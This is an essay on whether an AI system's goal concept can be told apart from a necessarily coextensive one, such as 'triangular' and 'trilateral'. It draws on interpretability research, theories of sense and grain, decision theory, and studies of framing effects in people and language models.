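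Later work questioned whether the clock and pizza algorithms differ. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouping neurons that work with the same circle and studying each group as a whole. In both networks, the groups' activity formed the same flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. They concluded that both networks use the same algorithm and that the clock algorithm, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description of what the networks share. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, for example about four apart, and combining the groups leaves one answer.

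*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still draws the distinction. It uses Zhong and colleagues' measure, on which its networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well on the clock side. It also reports that the mathematical components of either algorithm accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in an artificial example of the other, so a good fit to one is poor evidence against the other.

The same disagreement could arise over the angle network and the side network. Described abstractly, both check whether a figure is closed, count something and compare the count with three. A more detailed description would add that one counts angles and the other counts sides. An intervention can establish this difference, but that leaves open whether the networks have different concepts.

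### Whether vision models count sides at all

A network may also recognise triangles without counting anything. *Forgotten Polygons* (Rudman, Golovanevsky et al., 2025) tested whether 13 vision-language models could name pictured regular polygons and say how many sides each had. G-LLaVA named 93 per cent of the triangles correctly but gave the right number of sides for only 12 per cent. LLaVA-Next named 94 per cent of the hexagons correctly but never said that they had six sides. GPT-4o named 92 per cent of the heptagons correctly and gave the right number of sides for 58 per cent. When asked in words alone, all the underlying language models gave the right number of sides for each polygon. The paper concludes that the vision-language models matched pictures to familiar shapes instead of counting sides.

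Current models count much better than those did. On Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3 per cent, though the benchmark tests counting objects, not sides.

Models still often recall a number instead of counting. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on pictures of familiar things edited to have an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on normal pictures to 49.5 per cent on edited ones, on which people scored 97.5 per cent. In about three-quarters of their errors, the models gave the usual number. Telling them that the counts might be unrealistic raised their accuracy by only 4.3 points.

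If a triangle-maker works like this, it recognises a triangle first and recalls the number three as a result. Overwriting the number would therefore change what the system says about the figure's sides but not whether it accepts the figure, as in the table's "counts unused" column.

Rudman and colleagues used only closed figures, so a correct answer of seven would not show whether a model had counted sides or corners. Asking for both counts in open paths, where the two differ, would help. If a system writes drawing commands, its written reasoning may also offer a clue. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) gave models the source code of drawings and asked them to count the shapes. In their reasoning, the models often grouped the vertices into shapes by following closed loops. A triangle-maker that checked its own commands this way would follow the path back to its starting point and count the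 vertices. A researcher should then change the vertex count first, because the system might get its side count, if it has one, from the vertices.

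## When a different computation is a different concept

Suppose the interventions show that the network accepts a closed drawing whenever its angle count is 3, whatever value the researcher gives its side count. This network recognises triangles by their angles. To conclude that its concept is *triangular* and not *trilateral*, the researcher must also assume that how a system recognises something determines which concept it has.

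### Spotting triangles and meaning "triangle"

Everyday cases count against that premise. Schoolchildren learn to check whether a number is divisible by 3 by adding its digits. The digits of 471 add up to 12, which is divisible by 3, so 471 is too. The check always works in base ten, because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 3. But a child who uses it and says that 471 is divisible by 3 is still making a claim about division. Similarly, someone may recognize triangles by their corners and mean by "triangle" what everyone else means. If each way of recognizing something produced its own concept, a person would have one concept for triangles seen on paper and another for triangles felt in the dark.

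The digit check is only a route because "divisible" means something else to the child, who could share 471 marbles among three people and would trust that result if the two methods disagreed. The methods do disagree in some other bases. In base eight, "21" stands for seventeen, and its digits add up to 3, but seventeen marbles don't divide into three equal shares. A child who understands division would drop the check there. So one way to tell which of several routes matches a concept is to make them conflict and see which one the thinker follows. A triangle-maker might normally accept drawings by a quick corner count, but follow its side count whenever a smudge made the two differ. *Trilateral* would then describe its concept better, even though it usually counts corners.

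Inferential role theorists can use this to reply to the objection. The recognition route is part of a concept's role in reasoning, and it matters more when the role includes little else. It is a small part of the role for a person, who knows many other things about triangles and also uses the word as other speakers do. It is nearly the whole role for a network that only checks closure, counts corners and gives a verdict. The inference from route to concept is therefore less secure for more capable systems, which are the ones whose goals researchers most want to read.

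In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose that a state of a network represents a property in a task if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform the task, and the state could misrepresent the property. The angle count meets all three conditions because it follows the number of angles, the verdict depends on it, and it can be wrong, as when a researcher sets it to 4 for a triangle. The side count in this network fails the second condition. But Geiger and colleagues assume for simplicity that a system's inputs and outputs already have contents, and work out only the contents of the states in between. Their conditions therefore support the claim that the network represents the number of angles, but don't settle whether its verdict, which is an output, means "three-angled" or just "triangle".

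Even the first claim needs more than one successful intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. When experimenters briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but birds with permanent damage there recover their song. The effects differ because sudden silencing also disrupts other regions. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say what operation a part performs and predict what else should change. If certain units hold the number of angles, and the network also works out angle sums, setting the units to 4 should raise the sum from 180 to 360 degrees without changing the perimeter. If only the verdict changes, the units might hold something less specific, such as how well the drawing resembles a triangle.

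### How finely to divide concepts

Some differences in computation seem too slight to make a different concept. A network could count corners clockwise or anticlockwise, and few people would say that this gives it a different concept of a triangle. Philosophers call the question of how finely to divide contents the problem of *grain*. Identifying a concept with the set of possible cases it applies to is too coarse, since it makes *triangular* and *trilateral* one concept. But treating every difference in computation as a difference in concept is too fine, because some of the procedures Sun and Toneva wrote for recognising permutations sort upwards and others sort downwards, and it would be odd to say that two networks have different concepts of a permutation because they sort in opposite directions.

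The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons for drawing both coarser and finer distinctions between contents. "It's windy and rainy" and "It's rainy and windy" seem to say the same thing, so we should not distinguish contents as finely as the sentences that express them. But a person with limited powers of reasoning may believe that A and B are both true without concluding that A is true, so a realistic account of belief may need finer distinctions than an account of what sentences say.

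Ways of distinguishing claims also don't fall on a single scale from coarse to fine. Lois Lane knows that Clark Kent is in New York without knowing that Superman is, so "Lois knows that" separates two claims about the same man. It doesn't separate "Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim Museum" from "The sentence 'Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim Museum' is true", since she understands how truth works. The word "because" separates the second pair but not the first. Clark's love of the museum explains why the sentence is true but can't explain itself. If it explains why Clark is in New York, though, it also explains why Superman is. A standard that suits explanations of why a network accepted a drawing may therefore not suit reports of what the network aims at.

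### Carnap's standard

In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), Carnap proposed a standard between these extremes. Two expressions are *intensionally isomorphic* if they combine their parts in the same way and each part has the same intension as its counterpart. "Figure with three angles" and "figure with three sides" have the same structure and apply to the same polygons in every possible case, but they are not intensionally isomorphic because "angle" and "side" apply to different things.

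Carnap's standard gives a different answer for words without parts. If a language treats "triangular" and "trilateral" as simple predicates, they are isomorphic because they have the same intension. Alonzo Church raised this difficulty in 1954 with two simple predicates of positive whole numbers. One applies to numbers less than 3, and the other to any n for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. By Fermat's Last Theorem, they apply to the same numbers, so Carnap's standard makes them interchangeable. But for centuries people could doubt the theorem without doubting that a number less than 3 is less than 3.

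The answer for a network under Carnap's standard therefore depends on whether its final state includes the corner count as a part or is only a yes or no.

### Sense as an algorithm

The logician Yiannis Moschovakis proposed in *Sense and Denotation as Algorithm and Value* (1994) that the sense of an expression is the algorithm that computes what it refers to. On this view, the sense of "three-angled" is something like finding a figure's angles, counting them, and comparing the count with three. The view suits a network well, since a network may literally carry out such steps.

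Moschovakis later gave a test for whether two expressions have the same sense. One breaks each expression into its simplest parts and a rule for combining them. The expressions have the same sense if one can pair their parts, including the rules, so that both members of each pair refer to the same thing. "Three-angled" and "three-sided" differ in sense because a figure's angles are not its sides. "Windy and rainy" has the same sense as "rainy and windy" because the parts match and "and" gives the same result in either order.

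| Pair | Same possible cases? | Same by Carnap's standard? | Same by Moschovakis's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three-angled" and "three-sided" | yes | no | no |
| "Triangular" and "trilateral", as words without parts | yes | yes | yes |
| "Windy and rainy" and "rainy and windy" | yes | no | yes |
| "Reads 1 to 10 when sorted upwards" and "reads 10 to 1 when sorted downwards" | yes | no | no |

The two proposals seem too fine-grained in the last row. Their defenders can rightly reply that the two phrases about sorting differ in sense, but the difficulty remains because neither phrase seems to give the sense of "permutation". A network that sorts a list is using one method of reaching a verdict, and the proposal that sense is an algorithm doesn't explain when an algorithm for reaching a verdict is also the sense of the concept.

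Renaming each number n as 11 − n turns sorting upwards into sorting downwards. Corners and sides can be exchanged in much the same way. If we join the midpoints of neighbouring sides of a convex polygon, each side of the old polygon gives one corner of the new one, so counting the sides of the first is counting the corners of the second. Anyone who dismisses the direction of sorting as a matter of labels because of the renaming therefore has a reason to ignore the difference between angles and sides too.

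A more basic problem is that there is no agreed account of what an algorithm is. Moschovakis has tried to define the term precisely, and Geiger and colleagues cite his attempt but leave the question open.

### Choosing a level of detail

Sun and Toneva argue that we can't sensibly ask whether two algorithms are the same until we choose a level of abstraction. They call an algorithm described at a chosen level an "interpretation", and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The upward and downward procedures are the same if the description is "sort the list, then check it", but different if it includes the direction. Their similarity scores come in degrees, so the scores don't determine how similar two algorithms must be to count as the same.

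This fits a view that many philosophers of science hold about mechanisms in general. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the true one. It recommends judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change what the network does.

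If we apply the recommendation to goals, what a machine wants depends partly on how much detail an observer cares about. This is uncomfortable because what a person wants doesn't seem to depend on that, and we might expect the same of a machine. But choosing a level of detail doesn't make the answer arbitrary. Whether two houses have the same floor plan depends on whether fitted cupboards count, and once we have decided that, the answer depends only on the houses. Similarly, a researcher who decides that the difference between angles and sides matters, and the direction of counting doesn't, can still find out by experiment whether a network uses angles or sides.

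### Many computations that fit one network

That last step assumes that experiments can single out one computation at the chosen level. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network learned *exclusive or*, which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. This task has necessarily coextensive descriptions. "At least one is on, and not both" always gives the same answer as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", but the two combine different parts. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas that a network of that depth could carry out.

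They first looked for *circuits*, subsets of the network that perform the task on their own. They found 85 perfect ones and could read each as a series of logical steps in 535.8 ways on average, or about 45,500 readings in total. They then took two of the formulas and searched for groups of units that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of the formula would. This gave 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula, so the network passed the causal tests for both.

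As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four tasks.

Exclusive or provides unusually little evidence because its four possible inputs allow few distinct swaps. Polygons and open chains allow far more. But a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

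The numbers also depend on how freely a researcher may look for a variable. In many experiments, the researcher uses a mapping to translate the network's activity into new variables, replaces one variable's value with its value on another input, and translates the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the mapping can take any form, it can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. Their proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that activity in every layer can lead to any output, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network performs the task.

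The triangle-maker shows why such freedom is a problem. No closed drawing produces the state A = 3 and S = 4, so when the mapping is unrestricted, the choice of mapping determines which pattern of activity counts as that state. The same network seems to use angles if the chosen pattern leads to "yes", and sides if it leads to "no". Sutter and colleagues matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for completing sentences about people giving things to each other. The models' responses to interventions agreed with the algorithm 100 per cent of the time, even though the models could not do the task.

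*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous false positive. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper lists similar findings for most methods of interpreting networks, and argues that many of them have a deeper cause than the salmon's. Methods that only record activity suffer from *underspecification*, because many explanations fit the same records. Methods that intervene suffer from *overdetermination*, because a network may contain several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce its behaviour. For example, if a triangle-maker accepts a drawing when either its angle count or its side count is 3, a report that names only one of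 these counts is incomplete.

Researchers' own choices also add variation. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using a task like the one about John and Mary. The searches varied seven choices, such as how to score a circuit and how to switch off the parts outside it, and every option came from published software. Mahale ran only 15,840 of the 18,480 planned combinations because one search method crashed. Of the combinations run, 7,561 found a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.

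Two combinations gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) located the behaviour in many components in the model's early layers, and the next most common (28.5 per cent) in a few components in its late layers. Part of the disagreement came from circuits of different sizes. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed, against 38.2 per cent for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real, but too unreliably for two analysts to expect the same answer.

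Mahale's statements are about where a computation happens, and two analysts could disagree about that while agreeing that a network counts corners. But the circuits also differed in which examples they got right, agreeing hardly more than they would by chance, so they were performing different computations. The study covers one small model and one task, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

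### Ways to narrow the choice

An obvious remedy is to restrict the mappings, and most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations, which can mix units together but can't work as lookup tables. In the 2025 experiments, the match between algorithm and network under linear mappings improved roughly as the network's own performance did, as we would expect if the mapping finds something that training put there. But linear mappings can also miss structure that the network has. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the sequences in a form no linear mapping can separate.

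Linear mappings can mislead as well. Suppose a network's activity includes a quantity d that records some feature but affects nothing later, and a quantity v that controls the output. Replacing d with its value d′ from another input changes nothing. But a mapping may treat the diagonal between d and v as a single variable, and swapping that variable changes v by

((d′ − d) + (v′ − v)) / 2.

A difference in d alone now changes the output, although the network never uses d. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with grammar. A language model may have one direction of activity that separates "man" from "woman" and another that determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". A mapping that links them can make it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural. They found false variables of this kind in trained models on two tasks, grammatical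 agreement and two-digit addition, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the same way, a side count that a triangle-maker never uses could look like the basis of its verdict.

A better safeguard is to test an explanation on cases that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted an unrestricted mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it failed. A researcher could fit a mapping on triangles and quadrilaterals, then test it on hexagons, open chains and new drawing styles. A lookup table would have no entries for these, while a mapping that captured a real angle count should keep working. This test rules out accidental matches, but it can't distinguish between two real counts that both affect the verdict.

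Researchers can also run the same search on networks whose computation they already know. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing results with those from randomly initialised networks, and calls this a low bar. A stricter control would use some networks built to count angles and others built to count sides. If the search reports angles in both groups, it can't show which of the two the triangle-maker counts, however accurately its mappings predict the effects of interventions. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for whatever stays the same across training runs, and cite studies in which the overall procedure stayed fairly constant while the components that carried it out changed. If that is common, the finding that a network counts corners may be more stable than a list of the units that do the counting.

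Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Someone who wants only to predict and control a triangle-maker could treat its rival descriptions the same way, but this gives up on finding out which concept the network has.

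Even a researcher who keeps that question can't answer it by looking for the algorithm that best fits the network. Suppose a network that counts corners misses one in a smudged drawing of a triangle and rejects the drawing. An algorithm that counts corners in every drawing except that one fits the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network made no mistake. To say that the network miscounted, the researcher has to prefer the simpler algorithm that counts corners in every drawing, though it fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues accept this, and suggest that simpler algorithms may predict new cases better, or that a larger system may treat the odd response as an error and correct it.

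## Whether the difference changes what an agent does

Someone who uses a triangle-maker may care only about what it does, not which concept its goal contains. A short argument shows that the difference between *triangular* and *trilateral* can never change an ideal agent's choices, but real agents violate the argument's assumptions in several ways.

### Why the rankings must be equal

For each possible outcome w of an agent's actions, let T(w) be 1 if the agent has made a triangular polygon and 0 otherwise, and let L(w) be 1 if it has made a trilateral polygon and 0 otherwise. Every triangular polygon is trilateral and vice versa, so T(w) = L(w) for every w.

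Suppose one agent values each outcome at T(w) and another values it at L(w), and the two agents have the same beliefs. If P(w | a) is the probability of outcome w given action a, the expected values of the action are

V_T(a) = Σ_w P(w | a) · T(w)

V_L(a) = Σ_w P(w | a) · L(w)

The two sums match term by term, so V_T(a) = V_L(a) for every action a, and the agents rank all their actions the same way. The same holds if both agents want as many triangles as possible, dislike risk, or weigh triangles against money, because each change puts equal quantities into both calculations. Their goals would give them the same reasons to accept or refuse any series of bets and bargains we offered them.

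Two goals that rank outcomes the same way can still leave some outcomes tied. Neither agent cares whether its triangle is large or small, so something other than its goal must determine the size. An agent that checks corners might fall into the habit of drawing sharp ones, and an agent that checks sides might draw long, clean strokes. An observer could notice these habits, but neither goal gives any reason for them.

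The argument assumes that the agents give probability only to outcomes that are really possible, value an outcome the same way however they describe it, and can tell a triangle from anything else.

### An agent that has not done the geometry

In Stalnaker and Lewis's model of belief, believing something means ruling out the possible cases where it is false. The model has a consequence called *logical omniscience*. If an agent believes A, then A is true in every case the agent leaves open. If A entails B, then B is also true in all those cases, so the agent believes B too. By similar reasoning, the agent believes every logical truth and never believes both a claim and its negation.

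No real thinker is like this. A pupil can accept the axioms of geometry without knowing all the theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can reinterpret the model as describing what an agent's beliefs commit it to, but that we then still lack an account of what the agent actually believes. That matters here because an agent acts on its actual beliefs.

Consider equilateral triangles, which have three equal sides, and equiangular triangles, which have three equal angles. Among triangles the two concepts are necessarily coextensive, though not among four-sided figures. If the angles A, B and C lie opposite the sides a, b and c, the law of sines gives

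a / sin A = b / sin B = c / sin C.

If a triangle's angles are equal, their sines are equal, and so are the sides. Conversely, if the sides are equal, the sines are equal. Two different angles in a triangle could have the same sine only if they added up to 180 degrees, which would leave 0 degrees for the third angle, so the angles are equal too.

Suppose we tell an agent to make an equiangular triangle, and the agent has never seen the proof that a triangle is equiangular exactly when it is equilateral. It can buy a ruler for 1 unit, cut three rods to the same length and join their ends. Or it can buy a protractor for 3 units and draw a line at 60 degrees from each end of a base. Success is worth 10 units. The agent is sure that the ruler will give it equal sides and that the protractor will give it equal angles, but it assigns a probability of only p that a triangle with either feature also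 has the other. The expected value of buying the ruler is then 10p − 1, and that of buying the protractor is 10 − 3 = 7. If we had asked for an equilateral triangle, the expected values would be 10 − 1 = 9 for the ruler and 10p − 3 for the protractor.

| Instruction | Agent's confidence in the link | Value of ruler | Value of protractor | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equiangular | p = 0.5 | 4 | 7 | protractor |
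| Equilateral | p = 0.5 | 9 | 2 | ruler |
| Equiangular | p = 1 | 9 | 7 | ruler |
| Equilateral | p = 1 | 9 | 7 | ruler |

Both methods produce a triangle with equal sides and equal angles, so the drawings would not show which instruction the agent had received. The receipts would, because the agent that wants equal angles wastes 2 units on the more expensive tool.

The agent doesn't need a proof to stop wasting resources on the protractor. The protractor is the better buy only while 7 > 10p − 1, or p < 0.8, and an agent that had measured a few dozen triangles with equal sides would probably pass that point. More capable reasoners will miss fewer equivalences, but any agent with limited time will miss some. It is unlikely to miss the equivalence of *triangular* and *trilateral*, since proving it takes only a few lines of counting.

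### Preferences over descriptions

Standard decision theory can't describe the agent with the protractor. It assigns probabilities over possible outcomes, and no possible outcome contains a triangle with equal sides and unequal angles. Such a triangle therefore gets probability 0, which makes p equal to 1.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) avoids this by letting agents choose between written instructions, such as "if t, then do a, otherwise do b", where t is a statement about the world. Each agent also has a *theory*, the set of statements it takes for granted. Let s be "the sides are equal" and t be "the angles are equal". An agent whose theory doesn't connect s and t can give some probability to each of the four combinations of true and false. Adding "s if and only if t" to its theory removes the two combinations in which one is true and the other false.

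Blume and colleagues require the agent's preferences to satisfy a condition called *cancellation*. Roughly, if two collections contain exactly the same choices, the agent can't prefer every choice in one collection to the choice paired with it in the other. This rules out preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. They prove that such an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility over some set of cases that fits its own theory, and that it must be indifferent between any two choices its theory makes equivalent.

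The equal-ranking argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Two necessarily coextensive goals must produce the same choices if the agent's theory makes them equivalent, but may produce different choices if only geometry does. Blume and colleagues suggest measuring the agent's framing bias by the probability it gives to cases where one statement is true and the other false. This probability falls to zero once the agent accepts the equivalence.

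Blume and colleagues' main illustration is a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues in which people chose between two treatments for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation therapy, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Another group read the same facts as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Among those who read about survival, 18 per cent preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read about deaths. On Blume and colleagues' account, some people's theories did not connect "90 live" with "10 die".

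This is hard to believe as a claim about arithmetic, since almost everyone knows that 90 and 10 make 100. It is more plausible that people knew the fact but didn't use it. The model can't distinguish an agent who doesn't know a fact from one who knows it but fails to apply it.

In other theories, the description can matter even to an agent that has the equivalence in mind. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reviews several of them, including games in which a player's utility depends directly on the language that describes the situation. In the notation above, the agent's utility would be U(w, d), where d is a description of the outcome w. U(w, "three-angled") could then be higher than U(w, "three-sided"), so the equal-ranking argument would not apply.

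Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, argues that such preferences can be rational. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter or abandon his fleet. He prefers following the goddess's will to failing his ships, and he prefers failing his ships to murdering his daughter, though he knows that following the goddess's will *is* murdering his daughter. In Bermúdez's view, people prefer outcomes under a description, so these preferences are *quasi-cyclical* and don't form a plain cycle. He thinks they are reasonable when a situation is complex enough that each description brings out a real reason that the other hides.

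Critics reply that we can describe Agamemnon without giving up the standard theory. Weisel and Zultan (2022) argue in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon likes one aspect of the sacrifice and hates another, as a buyer may like a car's engine and hate its price. *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022) proposes counting frames among the objects of choice. On this view, two framings of one event are two objects, and an agent may value them differently without breaking any rule.

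These replies save the rule but do little to help predict behaviour. Imagine a triangle-maker that would rather draw a three-angled figure than leave the page blank, and would rather leave the page blank than draw a three-sided figure, while knowing that it can't do one without the other. These preferences don't determine whether it draws. To predict its choice, an observer would need to know which description guides it, so a difference in sense would matter a great deal. But nothing in the training of a simple triangle-maker would give it a reason to like angles and dislike sides. Bermúdez's own cases involve duties, ambitions and family, and such preferences are more likely to occur in moral goals than in geometric ones.

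### Detectors that make mistakes

Even an agent with perfect geometry has to recognise triangles somehow. Suppose that one agent uses an angle detector and another uses a side detector. Each detector wrongly accepts 1 per cent of drawings that are not triangles, and the two make their mistakes independently. Each agent searches the same 10,000 drawings, none of which is a triangle. On average,

drawings that pass the angle detector: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

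drawings that pass both detectors: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

So about 99 drawings fool only the angle detector, 99 fool only the side detector, 1 fools both, and the other 9,801 fool neither.

This difference is between the detectors, not the ideal concepts, because none of the 199 drawings that a detector misclassifies is triangular or trilateral.

The difference can still change what the agents do, especially if they search hard. Suppose that each agent picks the easiest drawing to make that its detector accepts, and that fakes are easier to make than real triangles. The agents pick the same fake only if the easiest of the 199 is the one that fools both detectors, which has a probability of 1 in 199. So two agents that a researcher would describe as wanting triangles would almost always pick different fakes.

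Real detectors would probably not be independent. Both networks check whether an outline is closed, so a gap too small for that check to detect could fool both. If half the drawings that fool one detector also fool the other, 50 will pass both instead of 1. Different mistakes also don't show that two systems have different concepts, because two corner-counting networks trained from different random starting points will disagree about some smudged drawings too. To learn whether counting corners leads to characteristic mistakes, a researcher would have to check whether two corner-counting networks share more errors with each other than either shares with a side-counting network.

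An engineer can also use the equivalence to catch errors. Since no closed figure has three angles without three sides, one of the detectors must be wrong whenever they disagree. Requiring both to accept a drawing cuts the expected number of fakes accepted from 100 to 1, but it also means rejecting more real triangles. If each detector independently rejects 1 per cent of real triangles, the pair rejects 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent.

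An agent that wants triangles and treats its detector as fallible evidence of them has a reason to add the second detector itself, while an agent that wants whatever its angle detector accepts does not. The second agent's goal concept applies to the 100 fakes, so it is not coextensive with *triangular*, and a researcher can find that out by showing the agent the fakes.

### Framing effects in people

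A *framing effect* occurs when people choose differently because of how the options are described. In the best-known experiments, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between a programme certain to save 200 of 600 people and a gamble. Most people chose the certain option when it was described as saving lives, but they tended to choose the gamble when the same option was described as letting 400 people die. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports that a 1998 meta-analysis found the effect reliable, though its size depended on the design of the task.

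Some of these descriptions are not strictly equivalent. A reader could take "saves 200" to mean "saves at least 200", whereas "400 die" suggests an exact number. But people also make choices that this kind of ambiguity doesn't explain. In one experiment that Blume and colleagues describe, people offered to pay more for insurance that covers hospital stays for any disease or accident than for insurance that covers them for any reason, even though the second policy covers at least as much as the first.

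Bermúdez reports that people in the classic experiments usually don't notice that the two descriptions match. They tend to back away from their choices when someone points it out, and showing them both descriptions together weakens the framing effect. This suggests that most human framing effects resemble the protractor purchase, where an agent fails to connect two descriptions and would choose differently if it did.

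### Language models and equivalent wordings

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test on language models in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 scenarios about medicine, money, careers and law, and asked seven models whether someone should go ahead with a risky plan. One version of each question gave the chance of success, such as 80 per cent, and another gave the chance of not succeeding, 20 per cent. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

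The models' answers differed between the two versions in 32.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 33.4 per cent for GPT-5 and 22.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63 per cent. The most common change was from "uncertain" after reading about success to "no" after reading about failure. In a smaller test on three of the models, the two versions disagreed much more often than repeated runs of the same version did, so chance does not explain the result.

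These models surely know that an 80 per cent chance of success leaves a 20 per cent chance of failure. The kind of agent Blume and colleagues describe would be indifferent between the two versions once its theory included that fact. Either the models knew the fact and didn't apply it, or the descriptions themselves affected how the models valued the plan. Stating both probabilities cut the rate of change from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, but it also made the two prompts more alike, so the drop doesn't settle which explanation is right.

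Larger effects appear when models must answer at once. Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models problems like the one about saving 600 people and asked for a single letter, without any reasoning first. The models chose the safe option more often when the text described gains than when it described losses, and the gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. When the models could read up to four cards with more information about the options, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66.

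More information therefore doesn't reliably remove the effect. GPT-4.1's gap shrank, but this may not show that the model came to see the two descriptions as equivalent, since most of the cards gave new reasons to avoid the gamble. These models are from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the current ones.

Training models to reason may make them less sensitive to how a choice is described. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and 360 people on choices between gambles. Whether the gambles were worded as gains or losses barely affected models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but it strongly affected conversational models, more than it affected people. But their formula gives the highest consistency score to a model that reverses its choice between the two versions. This makes sense if the second version turns each possible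 win into an equal loss, but then the two versions are different gambles rather than two descriptions of the same one. And GPT-5, also a reasoning model, changed its advice in a third of Zhang and colleagues' cases. So reasoning probably reduces sensitivity to some descriptions without removing it.

The largest difference comes from a test whose two wordings are not quite equivalent. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote for option A or option B in an imagined worldwide ballot. In the first wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of people choose B. In the second, people who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B 4.3 per cent of the time under the first wording and 68.8 per cent under the second. But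 the second wording doesn't state that choosing A is safe, and it leaves out what happens in a tie. A careful reader with no framing bias might therefore find B more attractive under the second wording, so the gap of 64.5 points overstates the effect of description alone.

Yes-or-no questions can have a similar effect. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that most of the models tested tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, while the human participants did not. Answering "no" to "Should I keep the secret?" means telling it, while answering "no" to "Should I tell the secret?" means keeping it, so this tendency can reverse the action when only the question changes. This is sensitivity to the form of an answer, not to a way of thinking about the action.

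The experiments above concern choices between options. *Read and Ignore* (2026) comes closer to testing goals, because it reworded the open-ended prompts that start agents on their tasks. In an education scenario, the model Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs with the original prompt, 0 per cent with one rewording and 100 per cent with another, though all three prompts had the same meaning. Each figure rests on only ten runs, but the difference between 0 and 100 per cent is too large to be just noise.

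Together these results show that the equal-ranking argument is a poor guide to how current language models respond to instructions. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of sense, because "success" and "failure" also differ in tone, and either difference could lead a model to give more cautious advice. Angles and sides would make a better test because neither word sounds positive or negative. A researcher could ask a model to write a program that draws a triangle with three equal angles, and separately one that draws a triangle with three equal sides, then record whether each program checks angles or lengths, which tools it uses and what mistakes it makes. If the method followed the wording even in a model that could prove the two requests equivalent, tone would not explain the difference.

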